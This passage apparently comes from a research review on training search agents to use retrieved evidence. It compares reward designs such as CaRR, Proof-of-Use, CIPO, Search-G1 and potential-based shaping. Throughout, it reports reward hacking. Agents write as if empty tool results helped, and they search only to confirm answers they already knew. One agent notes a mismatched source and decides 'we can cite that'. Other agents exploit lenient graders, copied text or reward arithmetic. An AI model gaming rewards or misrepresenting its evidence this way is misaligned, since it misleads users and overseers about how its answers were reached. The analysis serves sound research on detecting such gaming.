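In the third step, the program checks whether the evidence forms a connected chain by starting from the answer and following names from one supported statement to the next. "Republican" appears in statement 3, which also contains Lingle, who appears in statement 1. Both statements therefore count, and the score is 2/3. If the agent had not supported statement 3, nothing would connect statement 1 to the answer and the score would be 0. This prevents an agent from getting credit for true facts about people unrelated to its answer.

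The full reward is:

R = A × (0.7 + 0.3 × score / highest score in the group)

If another attempt supports all three statements, the Hawaii path earns 0.7 + 0.3 × 2/3 = 0.9. If no attempt does better than 2/3, it earns 1.0. A wrong answer earns nothing, however good its evidence, which is the opposite of MedAgent-R1's approach. When the researchers also rewarded wrong answers for their evidence, a 4-billion-parameter agent's accuracy on BrowseComp fell from 17.5% to 13.3%. They explain that when few attempts at a question succeed, a wrong attempt with good evidence can earn more than the group's average, and training then reinforces it.

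CaRR improved accuracy more when the agents had a longer context limit. At the 64,000-token limit used in training, the 30-billion-parameter agent trained with CaRR beat one trained only on outcomes by an average of 2.6 points across four benchmarks. At twice that limit, it led by 6.0 points. On BrowseComp at the longer limit, outcome-only training lowered this agent's accuracy from 20.5% after supervised training to 18.9%, while CaRR raised it to 24.8%. The researchers attribute the difference to shortcuts taken by the outcome-only agents, which made fewer and fewer tool calls as training went on. The CaRR agents made more after an initial decline.

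The agents' evidence improved less than their accuracy. On a set of BrowseComp questions that all the 30-billion-parameter agents solved at the shorter limit, the average question had 10.1 statements:

| Training | Names identified | Also supported by citations | Also connected to the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 8.0 | 6.2 | 4.5 |
| Outcome-only | 7.5 | 5.3 | 4.0 |
| CaRR | 8.2 | 6.6 | 5.2 |

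After training with CaRR, the agent still documented only about half of what the question required. The connection step seems worthwhile, because leaving it out lowered the 4-billion-parameter agent's BrowseComp accuracy from 17.5% to 15.1%. Without it, the agent learned to find facts that matched single statements but had no link to its answer. As with VERITAS, too much weight on the path did harm, and raising the evidence share of the reward from 0.3 to 0.5 cut GAIA accuracy from 50.2% to 42.4%.

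The published examples show a benefit to the reader and a reason for caution. One question described a city through several clues and then asked who took over a scenic road nearby. The outcome-only agent guessed that the city was Ottawa or St. Paul, ignored the early clues and still gave the right answer, the St. Lawrence Parks Commission. The CaRR agent gave the same answer but identified the city as Kingston, Ontario, and cited a source for nearly every clue.

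In another example, one clue described a spy who accidentally blew his cover to a group of foreign officers in Asia. The CaRR agent found a source in which an old acquaintance recognised the man in Shanghai. In its last think block it noted the mismatch and added, "but we can cite that". The final response described the encounter accurately but listed it as satisfying the clue. The researchers present the question as fully solved, and the answer was right. But the agent was looking for something to cite for each clue, and a reader who saw only the list of clues and links might not notice that one source did not match its clue.

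### How reliable the graders are

All these rewards depend on a model judging whether one text supports another, which is hard when a claim is nearly right. Leung, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?*, tested eight language models on 624 claims and their citations from a long report with planted errors. One claim described a Taylor series as a finite sum and cited a calculus textbook that defines it as an infinite one. The claim is false, even though the source is on the right subject and nearly every word of the claim matches it.

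The judges' F1 scores for deciding whether a source supported a claim ranged from 0.65 to 0.75, and the differences between them were within the margin of error. Larger models had no clear advantage. But judges with similar scores made different mistakes, some accepting too many bad citations and others rejecting too many good ones. Leung and colleagues warn that training would reinforce whichever bias the judge has. An agent trained with a lenient judge would learn that loose citations are acceptable, while a strict judge might lead it to avoid sound inferences. The test was deliberately difficult, with only 18.4% of the citations supporting their claims, so judges may do better on ordinary text.

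The other studies report higher agreement, but on easier or smaller samples. CaRR's judge matched human reviewers on 95.1% of 164 statements from ten paths. MedAgent-R1's entailment model found 84.2% of the unsupported claims in a sample of 200 pairs, and 87.5% of the claims it flagged were unsupported. If it wrongly flags even one claim, a right answer loses all its credit.

A judge's instructions can also be lenient. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) describes a reward for research reports in which a judge rates each cited statement as fully, partially or not supported. The prompt lets the judge rate a statement "fully supported" when the source covers most of it, and "partially supported" even when a small part contradicts the source. Under these rules, the claim about the Taylor series and the claim that confused cardiovascular events with deaths could both earn at least partial credit. Citation format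 makes up another 40% of the reward, so an agent could earn some reward for well-formatted citations that support nothing.

Most of these checks also miss citations that copy one another, since each copy supports the claim. Zhao and colleagues trained a grader that checks whether sources are independent. It gives reasons with its verdict, including which original evidence the citations trace back to, so a person can check the grader's work as well as the agent's. The grader gave exactly the right label in 83.9% of 1,160 test cases. Zhao and colleagues also describe a test for inflated scores. If all the retrieved support for a claim goes back to one original source, an honest answer cannot pass the independence check. A higher score on such a question means that the grader made a mistake or that the agent presented copies as independent evidence.

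### Replacing the evidence

Even a perfect grader of this kind would leave the question of causal faithfulness open. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their reward can enforce grounding but cannot ensure that the evidence influenced the agent's decision.

They did go beyond reading the path in a test on 800 questions. They replaced everything the finished agents retrieved with results for other, randomly chosen questions. In a second version, the agents got only a message that the search had found nothing relevant.

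| Training | Accuracy with normal results | With irrelevant results | With no results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 69.64% | 61.25% | 57.88% |
| Outcome-only | 74.56% | 69.38% | 67.75% |
| Full reward | 75.12% | 58.50% | 54.63% |

When the search results were irrelevant, accuracy fell by about 17 points for the agent with the full reward and by 5 for the outcome-only agent. This partly addresses the worry about causal faithfulness, because the two agents should have lost about the same amount if the full reward had changed only how the agent wrote its summary.

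The exact size of the drops is uncertain because part of each may come from a difference in questions. The figures for normal results are identical to the averages over the full benchmarks, about 7,000 questions, while the other two columns cover only the 800. Comparing the agents within one column avoids this problem. On the 800 questions with irrelevant results, the agent with the full reward scored nearly 11 points below the outcome-only agent, although the two were about equally accurate on the full benchmarks.

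The test also does not show how the agent depends on its evidence. The agent was prompted to say when the evidence is insufficient and trained with penalties for claims that the results did not support, so it may have learned to withhold some answers it already knew unless it had a source. Such an agent would lose accuracy when the results were irrelevant, even if its answers under normal conditions came from memory and it searched only for a source to support them. Chen and colleagues do not report how many of the lost correct answers became refusals and how many became wrong choices.

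The agent did not need the evidence for many other questions. With irrelevant results, it still got 58.5% right, well above chance on questions that mostly have four options. Under normal conditions, a reader could not tell those answers from the ones that depended on the evidence. The test also can't show whether a particular cited passage mattered, because it replaced all the results at once. A more revealing test would apply Abbas and colleagues' method for RAG systems to one passage at a time, changing a fact in it and checking whether the answer changes.

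## Evidence use measured by hiding or changing the evidence

MedAgent-R1 replaced the agent's evidence only after training. During training, other methods hide, delete or replace what the agent retrieved, and give it a higher reward if this changes what it writes.

*SelfCite* (2025) describes an early reward of this type, for models that cite sentences from a text they have been given. If a citation is necessary, removing the cited sentences should make the model's statement less likely. If it is sufficient, the statement should stay about as likely when the model sees only the cited sentences. Adding the two scores gives:

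Reward = log-probability of the statement given only the cited sentences − log-probability given everything except them

The log-probability is the natural logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to a piece of text. The comparison is harder for search agents because the reasoning and queries they write between searches carry information from one step to the next in the agents' own words.

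### Whether the agent notices a change

In *Proof-of-Use*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2025) define tool-call hacking as an agent earning a high reward for well-formed tool calls and right answers although its reasoning doesn't depend on what the tools return. They describe two symptoms, which are using one tool for nearly everything and writing as if the results had been useful when they were not.

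They saw both in DeepResearcher, an existing agent trained only on format and answers. When they retrained it with more tools, 94.6% of its calls went to web search, which returns titles and snippets, and only 3.2% to the browser that reads whole pages. This is poor tool use, but it doesn't show that the agent ignored the snippets. In a more direct test, Ma and colleagues replaced the text of a tool's response with the single word "content". In the example they print, DeepResearcher wrote that it had found the information, then moved on to its next check. They describe this behaviour as consistent across questions but give no rate.

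Their method, Proof-of-Use, gives every retrieved item an identifier. Each think block after the first must begin with two fields. The "helpful" field says yes or no about the latest results, and the "reference" field lists the items the agent is relying on, or "null" if there are none. A step earns +1 if the fields are well formed, agree with each other and contain only real identifiers, and −1 otherwise. An agent could meet these conditions without reading anything, so the program also changes the evidence and measures how the probability of "yes" in the helpful field responds:

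If the agent wrote "yes": reward = probability of "yes" with the real results − probability after unrelated text replaces the cited items

If the agent wrote "no": reward = probability of "yes" after relevant-looking text replaces one item − probability with the real results

Suppose the Hawaii agent cites the passage about Linda Lingle and gives "yes" a probability of 0.9. If the probability falls to 0.2 when the program replaces the passage with one about something else, the agent earns 0.7, but it earns nothing if the probability stays at 0.9. To save compute, the program tests only one step per attempt, chosen at random from those with valid citations. The total reward is the average of the citation score, this perturbation score and a score for the answer.

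The check shows that the agent can tell a relevant passage from an irrelevant one, but not that it used the passage. An agent that already knows Lingle's party could fill in the helpful field correctly each time and still answer from memory. In the "no" case, a language model writes the planted text, which only has to look relevant and may be false. The agent can therefore earn a reward for calling plausible but false text helpful.

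With the same tools, the agent trained with Proof-of-Use answered more questions correctly than DeepResearcher. Graded by a language model, it got 67.2% right on HotpotQA, compared with DeepResearcher's 61.7%, and 78.0% on 2WikiMultiHopQA, compared with 67.4%. Adding a useless tool also lowered its score less. On BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions, its score fell from 45.6 to 43.9, while the original DeepResearcher's fell from 38.9 to 31.8. When its tool returned only the word "content", the Proof-of-Use agent marked the result as unhelpful and tried another tool.

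These comparisons do not isolate the effect of the perturbation check, because Ma and colleagues first trained their agent on example paths written by GPT-5 and the reward had several other parts. Training on the examples alone was not enough; the resulting agent scored 45.5% on HotpotQA. Testing two steps per attempt made training more stable and improved the final result. But Ma and colleagues do not report how often the finished agent's answers changed when they altered its evidence.

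### Scoring the next step with the results hidden

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Information Policy Optimization for Search Agents*, apply the test to the agent's reasoning instead of a label. They want to discourage what they call prior-driven reasoning, in which an agent reaches a conclusion from memory and searches only to confirm it. Their method, CIPO, lets the agent finish an attempt as usual and then scores each search by what the agent wrote next:

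1. The program takes the think block and query that followed the search results.
2. It computes the log-probability of that text with the results visible.
3. It computes the log-probability of the same text with the results masked.
4. It subtracts the masked value from the visible one and divides by the number of tokens.

The mask works on attention, the mechanism by which a model uses earlier tokens to predict the next one. The results stay in the text, but the tokens being scored cannot draw on them. Because the text keeps its length and every token keeps its position, masking avoids the distortion caused by deleting a passage. The program scores the original text both with and without the mask, so the agent doesn't write anything new.

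The log-probability of a text is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. The score is therefore the average, over all the tokens, of:

ln(probability with results visible / probability with results masked)

Suppose the next step has only four tokens:

| Token | Results visible | Results masked | ln of the ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Second | 0.8 | 0.1 | 2.08 |
| Third | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 |
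| Fourth | 0.9 | 0.3 | 1.10 |

The last column adds up to 3.18, and dividing by four gives a score of about 0.79. A score near zero means the agent would have been about as likely to write the same text without the results. A negative score means the results made that text less likely.

The score can give credit to a passage that does not contain the answer. If the Hawaii agent doesn't know who the sixth governor was, masking the first passage makes it unlikely to write "Lingle" in its next query. The first search therefore earns a high score, even though the passage doesn't mention a party. If the agent already knew the name, masking the passage would make little difference to the query. A path in which the agent only pretends to learn from its searches should therefore score lower. None of the graders in the previous section could ensure this.

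CIPO compares each score with the others for the same question and combines it with the reward for the right answer. It needs no annotated evidence and no extra attempts. For a 7-billion-parameter model, the additional scoring lengthened each training step by 4.6%.

### What CIPO changed

Guo and colleagues trained agents with the outcome reward, with the masking score, and with both. They then measured how many paths depended on evidence that supported the reference answer, and how many depended on evidence that was irrelevant or pointed the wrong way. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the results were:

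| Training | Used supportive evidence | Used irrelevant evidence | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome reward only | 21.9% | 11.3% | 0.372 |
| Masking score only | 48.5% | 28.9% | 0.430 |
| Both | 60.7% | 9.1% | 0.504 |

With the masking score alone, the agent relied more on whatever it retrieved, good or bad. Adding the outcome reward made it selective, presumably because relying on irrelevant text tends to produce wrong answers.

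The score does not reflect the quality of the evidence, as Guo and colleagues showed in an experiment with a 3-billion-parameter model. They masked only the unhelpful passages when computing the score, which rewarded the agent for depending on them. Although the agent still received the outcome reward, its use of irrelevant evidence rose to 45.3%, compared with 10.6% for ordinary CIPO, and its F1 was 0.345 instead of 0.456.

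The gain in accuracy may be smaller than it appears in the table. The outcome-only row repeats the Search-R1 figures from the study's main comparison, but an agent trained with ordinary GRPO in another comparison had an F1 of 0.429. Compared with that agent's F1, the masking score alone barely raised F1, and the combination raised it by 0.075.

The main comparison method was IGPO, which rewards each turn for making the reference answer more likely. IGPO can reward a search that merely confirms a guess, as long as the model becomes more confident in the right answer. Guo and colleagues classified 41.9% of CIPO's paths as evidence-driven, compared with 29.9% of IGPO's. Among paths with right answers, the figures were 70.2% and 59.4%. During training, the share of prior-driven paths grew under IGPO and shrank under CIPO.

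However, the evidence-driven rates come from a judge model rather than masking. GPT-5.5 read the question, evidence, path and answer, and decided whether the agent had relied mainly on the evidence or on its own knowledge. These inputs don't show what the agent would have written without the evidence. An agent rewarded for text that depends on its passages will probably look evidence-driven to such a judge, even if some of its conclusions come from memory. The judge's criteria also overlap, since using evidence to verify an answer counts as evidence-driven, but using it only to confirm a hypothesis counts as prior-driven. Guo and colleagues checked the automatically selected evidence by hand but report no such check of the judge's verdicts.

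### Copied text can raise the score

A passage can change an agent's wording without affecting its conclusion. Suppose the Hawaii agent already knows the governor and her party. After the first search, it could copy Lingle's dates in office from the passage and then send the query it would have sent anyway. The dates are hard to predict without the passage, so they raise the score. In the four-token example, the score would still be 0.79 if the second and fourth tokens were copied dates and the first and third were the words that determine what the agent does next.

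Results for a related reward suggest that this is a practical concern. In *CTRL-RAG*, Tan, Jiao and colleagues (2026) train models that answer from a fixed set of documents without searching. Their reward measures how much less likely the model's whole response becomes when the supporting document that affects it most is removed. They print one response with a score for every token. Document numbers such as "2" and "3", a copied "1st, 1895", and some phrases that connect facts score highly. Tan and colleagues see this as a sign that the model finds and uses relevant material. But a document's number is hard to predict without the document, regardless of what the model concludes from it.

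The reward also adds up over tokens, so longer responses can receive a higher reward. Without a correction for length, the model soon learned to write repetitive answers that reached the output limit. Dividing by the square root of the length solved this, while dividing by the length itself hindered learning. CIPO divides by the length, so its agent can't increase its reward through length alone, but it can still do so by making a larger share of its text depend on the passages.

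There is also a theoretical reason to expect trouble with CIPO's score. Before the division by length, its expected value equals the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the model's behaviour with and without the results. KL divergence measures how different two probability distributions are, and it has no upper limit. *To Reason or to Fabricate* (2026), a study of models that have memorised answers to their training problems, considers rewarding a different KL divergence directly but rejects the idea, partly because a policy can raise the divergence without limit by writing text that would be almost impossible under the other condition, without reasoning any better.

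CIPO limits this by standardising the scores, keeping the policy close to a reference model and rewarding right answers, but none of these measures distinguishes a copied phrase from a conclusion. Guo and colleagues don't report how much of the score came from copying.

Copying is unlikely to explain all the benefits, since it would not by itself make agents more accurate. Tan and colleagues also compared their model's accuracy with and without documents. The difference grew by 6 points during training, while accuracy without documents stayed about the same, so the model had learned to get more from its documents.

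### What remains visible

CIPO masks only the latest results, so the agent can still use earlier results, its earlier reasoning and what it has already written in the current think block. If the first search already returned the fact that the second one found, masking the second has little effect, which is reasonable because the second passage added nothing new.

This is more of a problem within a single think block. Suppose the Hawaii agent writes that the passage describes Lingle as a Republican, then concludes that the answer is "Republican". With the passage masked, the first "Republican" may be hard to predict, but the second is easy to predict from the first. The score therefore detects where information enters the agent's text better than it detects what led to the conclusion. The formula also covers only think blocks and queries, so it doesn't test the final answer.

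When Guo and colleagues scored everything the agent wrote afterwards instead of only the next step, the 3-billion-parameter agent's F1 fell from 0.456 to 0.342. They attribute the drop to later searches and decisions, which make it hard to tell what the masked results contributed.

*LOTAPO* (Zhu, Wu and Wang, 2026) instead scores each search turn by its effect on the answer. It replaces the whole turn (the think block, the query and the results) with a placeholder, leaves all the later turns in place, and measures how much the log-probability of the reference answer falls. Zhu and colleagues argue that keeping the later turns gives credit to early evidence that becomes useful only when combined with something found later.

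On the Hawaii question, keeping the later turns would have the opposite effect and make the first search seem useless, although the agent could not have written the second query without it. With the first turn deleted, the second query still names Linda Lingle and the second passage still gives her party, so the reference answer would be almost as likely as before. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues avoided this problem when they deleted single documents, because they let the agent continue afresh from that point. That requires a new run for every deletion, while Zhu and colleagues only have to rescore existing text. Agents trained with LOTAPO averaged 0.326 on exact match over seven question sets, compared with 0.273 for IGPO, so the method may be a good way to train accurate agents even if it sometimes misjudges which search mattered.

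*CARE-3D* (2026) acknowledges the same difficulty. It describes a reward for models that reason about three-dimensional scenes, in which a placeholder replaces the evidence but the reasoning written afterwards stays and may already contain the conclusion. *IG-Search* partly avoids the problem by replacing both the retrieved documents and the agent's written summary of them.

*Evidence-Based Credit Assignment for Search-Augmented Language Models* (2026) goes further and leaves out everything the agent wrote. The program gives the model only the question and the retrieved documents, and measures how likely the model is to produce the reference answer. This prevents an agent from raising its score by hinting at possible answers in its reasoning, even after a failed search. But the score then measures how useful the documents are, not whether the agent used them. A reward meant to test the agent's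 use of evidence has to include some of the agent's own text, which may already give the answer away.

### Predicting whether the answer would change

*Search-G1* (Cheng, Ma et al., 2026) tests the final answer by deleting all the retrieved evidence and having the model answer again. It also tests whether the model needed to search at all. Running both tests on every attempt would take too much compute. The deletion test alone would require up to 16,000 extra answers for every 25 training updates, matching the number of ordinary attempts by the agent.

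Search-G1 therefore runs the tests on a sample and trains two small classifiers, called readouts, to predict the results for the rest. The readouts take as input the model's hidden states, which are the numbers it computes internally as it processes text.

The knowledge readout predicts whether the model can answer without searching. It uses the hidden state at the end of the prompt, before any search. To produce the readout's training examples, the program runs the model on each question with search disabled and checks the answer.

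The reliance readout uses the hidden state at the end of the answer to predict whether the answer would change without the evidence. To produce its training examples, the program deletes the retrieved text from a finished path, keeps the question, queries and reasoning, and has the model answer again. If the new answer differs from the original, the example counts as reliant.

With K for the knowledge readout's prediction and D for the reliance readout's, both between 0 and 1, the reward is:

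R = 1 + 0.6 × D × (1 − K) − 0.02 × C if the agent searched and answered correctly

R = 1 + 0.5 × K if it answered correctly without searching

R = 0.05 if the answer is wrong

R = −0.1 if the format is invalid

C is 1 if the agent searched more than once and 0 otherwise. Multiplying D by (1 − K) means that relying on evidence earns much only when the model needed the evidence. For the Hawaii question, which takes two searches, the rewards for a right answer might be:

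| Situation | K | D | Reward after two searches | Reward for answering directly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent needs the evidence and uses it | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1.466 | 1.05 |
| It seems to need the evidence but doesn't use it | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.034 | 1.05 |
| It knows the answer and searches anyway | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.986 | 1.45 |

The last row is the performative path that gets full marks from graders that only read it. Here it scores lowest among the right answers in the table. As with HiPRAG, the drawback is that the reader then has no passage to check.

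Both parts of the product, need and reliance, matter. When Cheng and colleagues rewarded reliance regardless of need, a 3-billion-parameter agent made 3.12 searches per question on 2WikiMultiHopQA instead of 2.81, and its exact match score fell from 0.368 to 0.347.

### Keeping the readouts up to date

Training changes the model's knowledge, its search behavior and the meaning of its hidden states, so a readout trained at the start soon makes poor predictions. About every 25 updates, Search-G1 therefore reruns the tests on the latest model and retrains both readouts, using 300 questions from outside the agent's training data.

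Cheng and colleagues measured the readouts by AUC, the chance that a readout gives a higher score to a random positive example than to a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5. For the 3-billion-parameter model at checkpoint 150, the results on 2WikiMultiHopQA were:

| Readout | Never retrained | Retrained |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | 0.482 | 0.786 |
| Reliance | 0.589 | 0.878 |

The readouts that were never retrained had become almost useless. Agents trained with them were nearly as accurate (0.357 exact match versus 0.368), but they searched more and did worse on tests of whether they followed their evidence. A developer who tracked only accuracy could easily miss the problem.

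The deletion test keeps the agent's reasoning, so the answer may stay the same because the reasoning already contains it. Cheng and colleagues repeated the test but also removed the intermediate reasoning. On Natural Questions and HotpotQA, the two versions gave the same result about 95% of the time. For the smaller model on Natural Questions, the share of answers that changed rose only from 72.4% to 74.7%. Keeping the reasoning therefore made little difference in these experiments, but the agents could search at most four times. It may matter more when an agent writes pages of notes before it answers.

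### Replacing facts

Cheng and colleagues also tested the finished agents in a way that they had not used in the reward. They took questions that an agent had answered correctly after searching, replaced the right answer in the retrieved documents with another name or value, and had the agent answer again. The share of answers that stayed the same was:

| Agent | Natural Questions, 3B | Natural Questions, 7B | 2WikiMultiHopQA, 3B | 2WikiMultiHopQA, 7B |
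|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search by prompting, no training | 6.9% | 6.1% | 8.5% | 7.9% |
| Search-R1 with a bonus for direct answers | 4.9% | 4.6% | 5.8% | 5.0% |
| Search-G1 | 3.4% | 2.8% | 3.1% | 2.6% |

Search-G1 did best, but even the untrained agent changed more than 90% of its answers, so there was little room for improvement. These agents seem to rarely ignore contradicting evidence, at least on short factual questions.

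The comparison also included agents rewarded according to how well GPT-5, after reading their paths, judged that the evidence supported their answers. On Natural Questions, 3.8% of the smaller agent's answers and 3.3% of the larger one's stayed the same. The difference from Search-G1 was within the margin of error for the smaller model and narrowly statistically significant for the larger one. GPT-5 couldn't test whether answers depended on the evidence by only reading the paths, but rewarding agents for its approval produced nearly as much dependence as Search-G1 showed.

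A changed answer does not prove that the agent understood the altered passage. Cheng and colleagues point out that the agent may copy the new text or be confused by the change. They computed a score that gives 1 point if the agent adopts the planted fact, 0.6 if it switches to something else and 0.3 if it keeps its original answer. On 1,024 questions from 2WikiMultiHopQA, counting only correct answers reached by searching, Search-G1 averaged 0.655 and Search-R1 averaged 0.534. Search-G1's average means that at most about half of its answers adopted the planted fact, while the rest stayed the same or changed to something else.

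The averages are also hard to reconcile with the table. Search-R1 could average 0.534 only if at least 22% of its answers stayed the same, but its figure for the full question set was 5.8%. Search-G1 did best in both tests. The untrained agent averaged 0.608, ahead of Search-R1, but did worse than Search-R1 in the table. The exact rates and the order of Search-R1 and the untrained agent are therefore uncertain.

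Deleting evidence and contradicting it can also give different results. In the check on Natural Questions, deletion left about 28% of the answers unchanged, while replacing a fact left only 3.4% of Search-G1's answers unchanged. The two samples differed, but the gap is plausible because an agent that remembers the answer can supply it when the passage is missing and still follow a passage that contradicts its memory. The way the tester changes the evidence therefore partly determines whether the agent's answer appears to depend on it.

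### What human reviewers found

Three annotators judged whether the retrieved evidence supported right answers that agents had reached by searching. They reviewed 180 answers from each agent, all based on the 3-billion-parameter model:

| Agent | Fully supported | Unsupported |
|---|---|---|
| Search by prompting, no training | 40.0% | 21.1% |
| Search-R1 with a bonus for direct answers | 47.2% | 17.2% |
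| Search-G1 without the reliance reward | 45.0% | 18.3% |
| Reward from GPT-5 reading the path | 67.8% | 8.3% |
| Search-G1 | 73.3% | 5.0% |

Search-G1 gives a reliance reward for correct answers that would change without the evidence. No part of its reward depends on whether a passage supports the answer, but training still produced better-supported answers. Nearly all of this improvement disappeared without the reliance reward. People judged the support, so the result also avoids the weakness of VERITAS, whose training reward and evaluation came from the same grader.

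The answers in the table came from different questions for each agent, so an agent could do well by answering mainly those with easy-to-find support. Cheng and colleagues therefore also compared the agents on the same 600 questions from Natural Questions. Search-G1 gave a right answer fully supported by its searches on 20% of them, compared with 21% for the agent rewarded by GPT-5 and 15% for Search-R1. The three agents gave right answers without support on 3%, 3% and 6% of the questions, respectively. In this comparison, testing for dependence worked about as well as having a strong model read the path, and its reward needs no calls to an external judge during training.

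Another audit compared human ratings of support with the advantages used in training. Among right answers to the same question, better-supported ones tended to receive larger advantages, with a correlation of 0.41. When Cheng and colleagues shuffled the reliance scores, the correlation fell to 0.02. So the readout ranks right answers roughly as a person would want, even though it relies on hidden states that readers cannot inspect.

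### Following evidence that is wrong

An agent that depends heavily on its evidence will also repeat the errors in it. Tan and colleagues call such answers "faithfully wrong", and multiply the reward by a correctness score so that these answers receive no reward. CIPO and Search-G1 also reward correct answers. Rewarding correctness helps when the training documents are mostly accurate, because following them usually leads to the reference answer, but it gives the agent little practice at recognising documents it should not follow.

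Tan and colleagues acknowledge a related limit. Their reward may penalise the model for giving a correct answer from memory when a retrieved document is wrong. An agent trained this way could learn to drop accurate knowledge whenever a page contradicts it, which would be a serious weakness on the open web.

The tests also can't distinguish an agent that rejects evidence after checking it from one that ignores it. Suppose a tester changes Lingle's party from "Republican" to "Democratic" in one of several passages. An agent that adopts the change gets full marks on Cheng and colleagues' scale. If another agent compares the passages, notices that one disagrees with the rest and keeps "Republican", it gets 0.3, the same as an agent that never read any of them.

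## Combining step rewards with the reward for the right answer

Developers rarely train a search agent on step scores alone, because an agent can write good queries and cite its sources properly but still give the wrong answer. They combine the scores with a reward for the right answer, and what the agent learns depends largely on the formula they use. The same groundedness score can have little effect under one formula and outweigh the reward for the right answer under another.

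The simplest formula, which VERITAS uses, is a weighted sum that multiplies the step score by a small weight and adds it to the outcome reward. MedAgent-R1 uses a gate, which gives the reward for a right answer only if the path passes a check. A potential-based reward rewards each step by the change in some measure of progress, such as the share of the necessary facts found so far, and subtracts the total of these step rewards when the attempt ends.

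### Four attempts at one question

Suppose an agent tries the Hawaii question four times. Two attempts are right and two are wrong, and in each pair the grader finds one path grounded and the other ungrounded. The weighted sum gives grounding a weight of 0.05, as in VERITAS. The table shows each attempt's total reward, with its GRPO advantage in brackets.

| Attempt | Weighted sum | Gate | Potential-based |
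|---|---|---|---|
| Right and grounded | 1.05 (+0.91) | 1 (+1.50) | 1 (+0.87) |
| Right and ungrounded | 1.00 (+0.82) | 0 (−0.50) | 1 (+0.87) |
| Wrong and grounded | 0.05 (−0.82) | 0 (−0.50) | 0 (−0.87) |
| Wrong and ungrounded | 0.00 (−0.91) | 0 (−0.50) | 0 (−0.87) |

These advantages use the sample standard deviation, which divides by three here instead of four. Dividing by four would make them all about 15% larger.

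Under the sum, the advantages of the two right attempts differ by only about 0.09, while those of right and wrong attempts differ by at least 1.6. The update therefore strengthens the ungrounded right answer almost as much as the grounded one. Under the gate, the advantages of the two right attempts differ by 2.0. This gives the agent a strong incentive to ground its answers, but a right answer without support gets no more reward than a wrong one. If none of the four attempts passes the check, every advantage is zero and the agent learns nothing from the question. A gate therefore works only if the agent already passes some of the time, and MedAgent-R1 started from an agent that had imitated well-supported examples.

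The potential-based reward gives both right attempts the same total, so it doesn't favour the grounded one over the ungrounded one. It can still affect which steps within an attempt get credit.

### When every answer is right, or every answer is wrong

As SOAR's label bonus showed, a small weight can matter a lot when the outcome reward is the same for the whole group. Suppose all four answers are right and two are grounded. Under the sum, the rewards are 1.05, 1.05, 1.00 and 1.00, with a standard deviation of about 0.029. The grounded attempts get an advantage of +0.87 and the ungrounded ones −0.87. A weight of 0.005 would give the same advantages, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which cancels the weight. The gate also gives these advantages, so a tiny bonus has the same effect as a gate on questions the agent always answers correctly.

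That may be what the developer wants, but the sum also favors grounded attempts when all four answers are wrong. The grounded ones get +0.87 and the ungrounded ones −0.87, so on the hardest questions the agent learns only to satisfy the grader. The gate gives all four attempts an advantage of zero. HiPRAG and Search-G1 also avoid most of this problem by multiplying, so that the step bonus depends on a right answer.

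Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, shows that even a small step reward can undermine the reward for success. The agents in the main experiments did household tasks in ALFWorld, a simulated environment, where success earned 10 points and failure none. At each step they also predicted what they would observe next, and earned 0.1 times the change in their prediction score. This could add at most 0.1 over a whole attempt. However, the agents often failed all four attempts at a task, and GRPO then amplified the small differences in prediction scores. The agents learned to stay where everything was predictable, so their predictions became perfect but they stopped completing tasks.

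Success ended at 0–1% whether the weight was 0.1, 0.03 or 0.01. When Wang kept the prediction reward but stopped dividing by the standard deviation, a 4-billion-parameter agent succeeded 51.6% of the time. The same training without the prediction reward reached 52.6%, so the change removed the harm, but the reward still brought no benefit. Keeping the division but discarding groups in which every attempt failed partly fixed the problem, with 39.6% success.

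A search agent can't retreat to a predictable room, and a groundedness score may be harder to perfect than these predictions, but the same arithmetic applies to any step score that varies among failed attempts. Without the division, the advantages in the all-right group above would be only ±0.025, and a small weight would again have a small effect.

### Paying only for progress

Step rewards caused problems long before language models. Klassen's (2016) lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, describe a 1998 experiment in which researchers trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away, so it rode in circles around the starting point.

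Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which extra rewards avoid this. Let s be the state before a step and s′ the state after it. For a search agent, the state is everything it has written and retrieved so far. The potential Φ assigns a number to each state, and the extra reward for the step is:

F = γ × Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

The discount factor γ, which is at most 1, makes later rewards count for less. According to the theorem, adding F to the original reward leaves the set of best policies unchanged, however poorly Φ measures progress. Conversely, unless the designer can assume more about the environment, any other addition except a rescaling of the original reward can make a worse policy look best in some environment.

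The reason is easiest to see with γ = 1. Suppose Φ is the share of necessary facts found, and an agent finds half of them with its first search and the rest with its second. Each search earns +0.5. When the agent answers, the potential drops from 1 to 0, so the agent loses 1. In general, each intermediate state's potential is added once and subtracted once, which leaves only Φ(end) − Φ(start). All attempts at a question start from the same state, so if Φ(end) is always zero, the extra rewards add the same amount to every attempt.

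The guarantee has several conditions:

- Φ must depend on the state alone, although *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) notes that the guarantee survives if Φ changes during training.
- The agent must receive F at every step, including the negative amounts for losing ground.
- Without discounting, every attempt must eventually end, and the potential must be zero when it does.

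Developers can easily miss the condition on the end state. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) shows why it matters with an example of two possible endings. The first gives a reward of 100 and has a potential of 10, while the second gives no reward and has a potential of 1,000. Starting from a potential of zero and without discounting, the agent receives a total of 110 for the first and 1,000 for the second, so it learns to prefer the ending with no reward. A search agent that kept its +1 for finding all the facts would have the same problem, because its total would again be the reward for the facts plus the reward for the answer.

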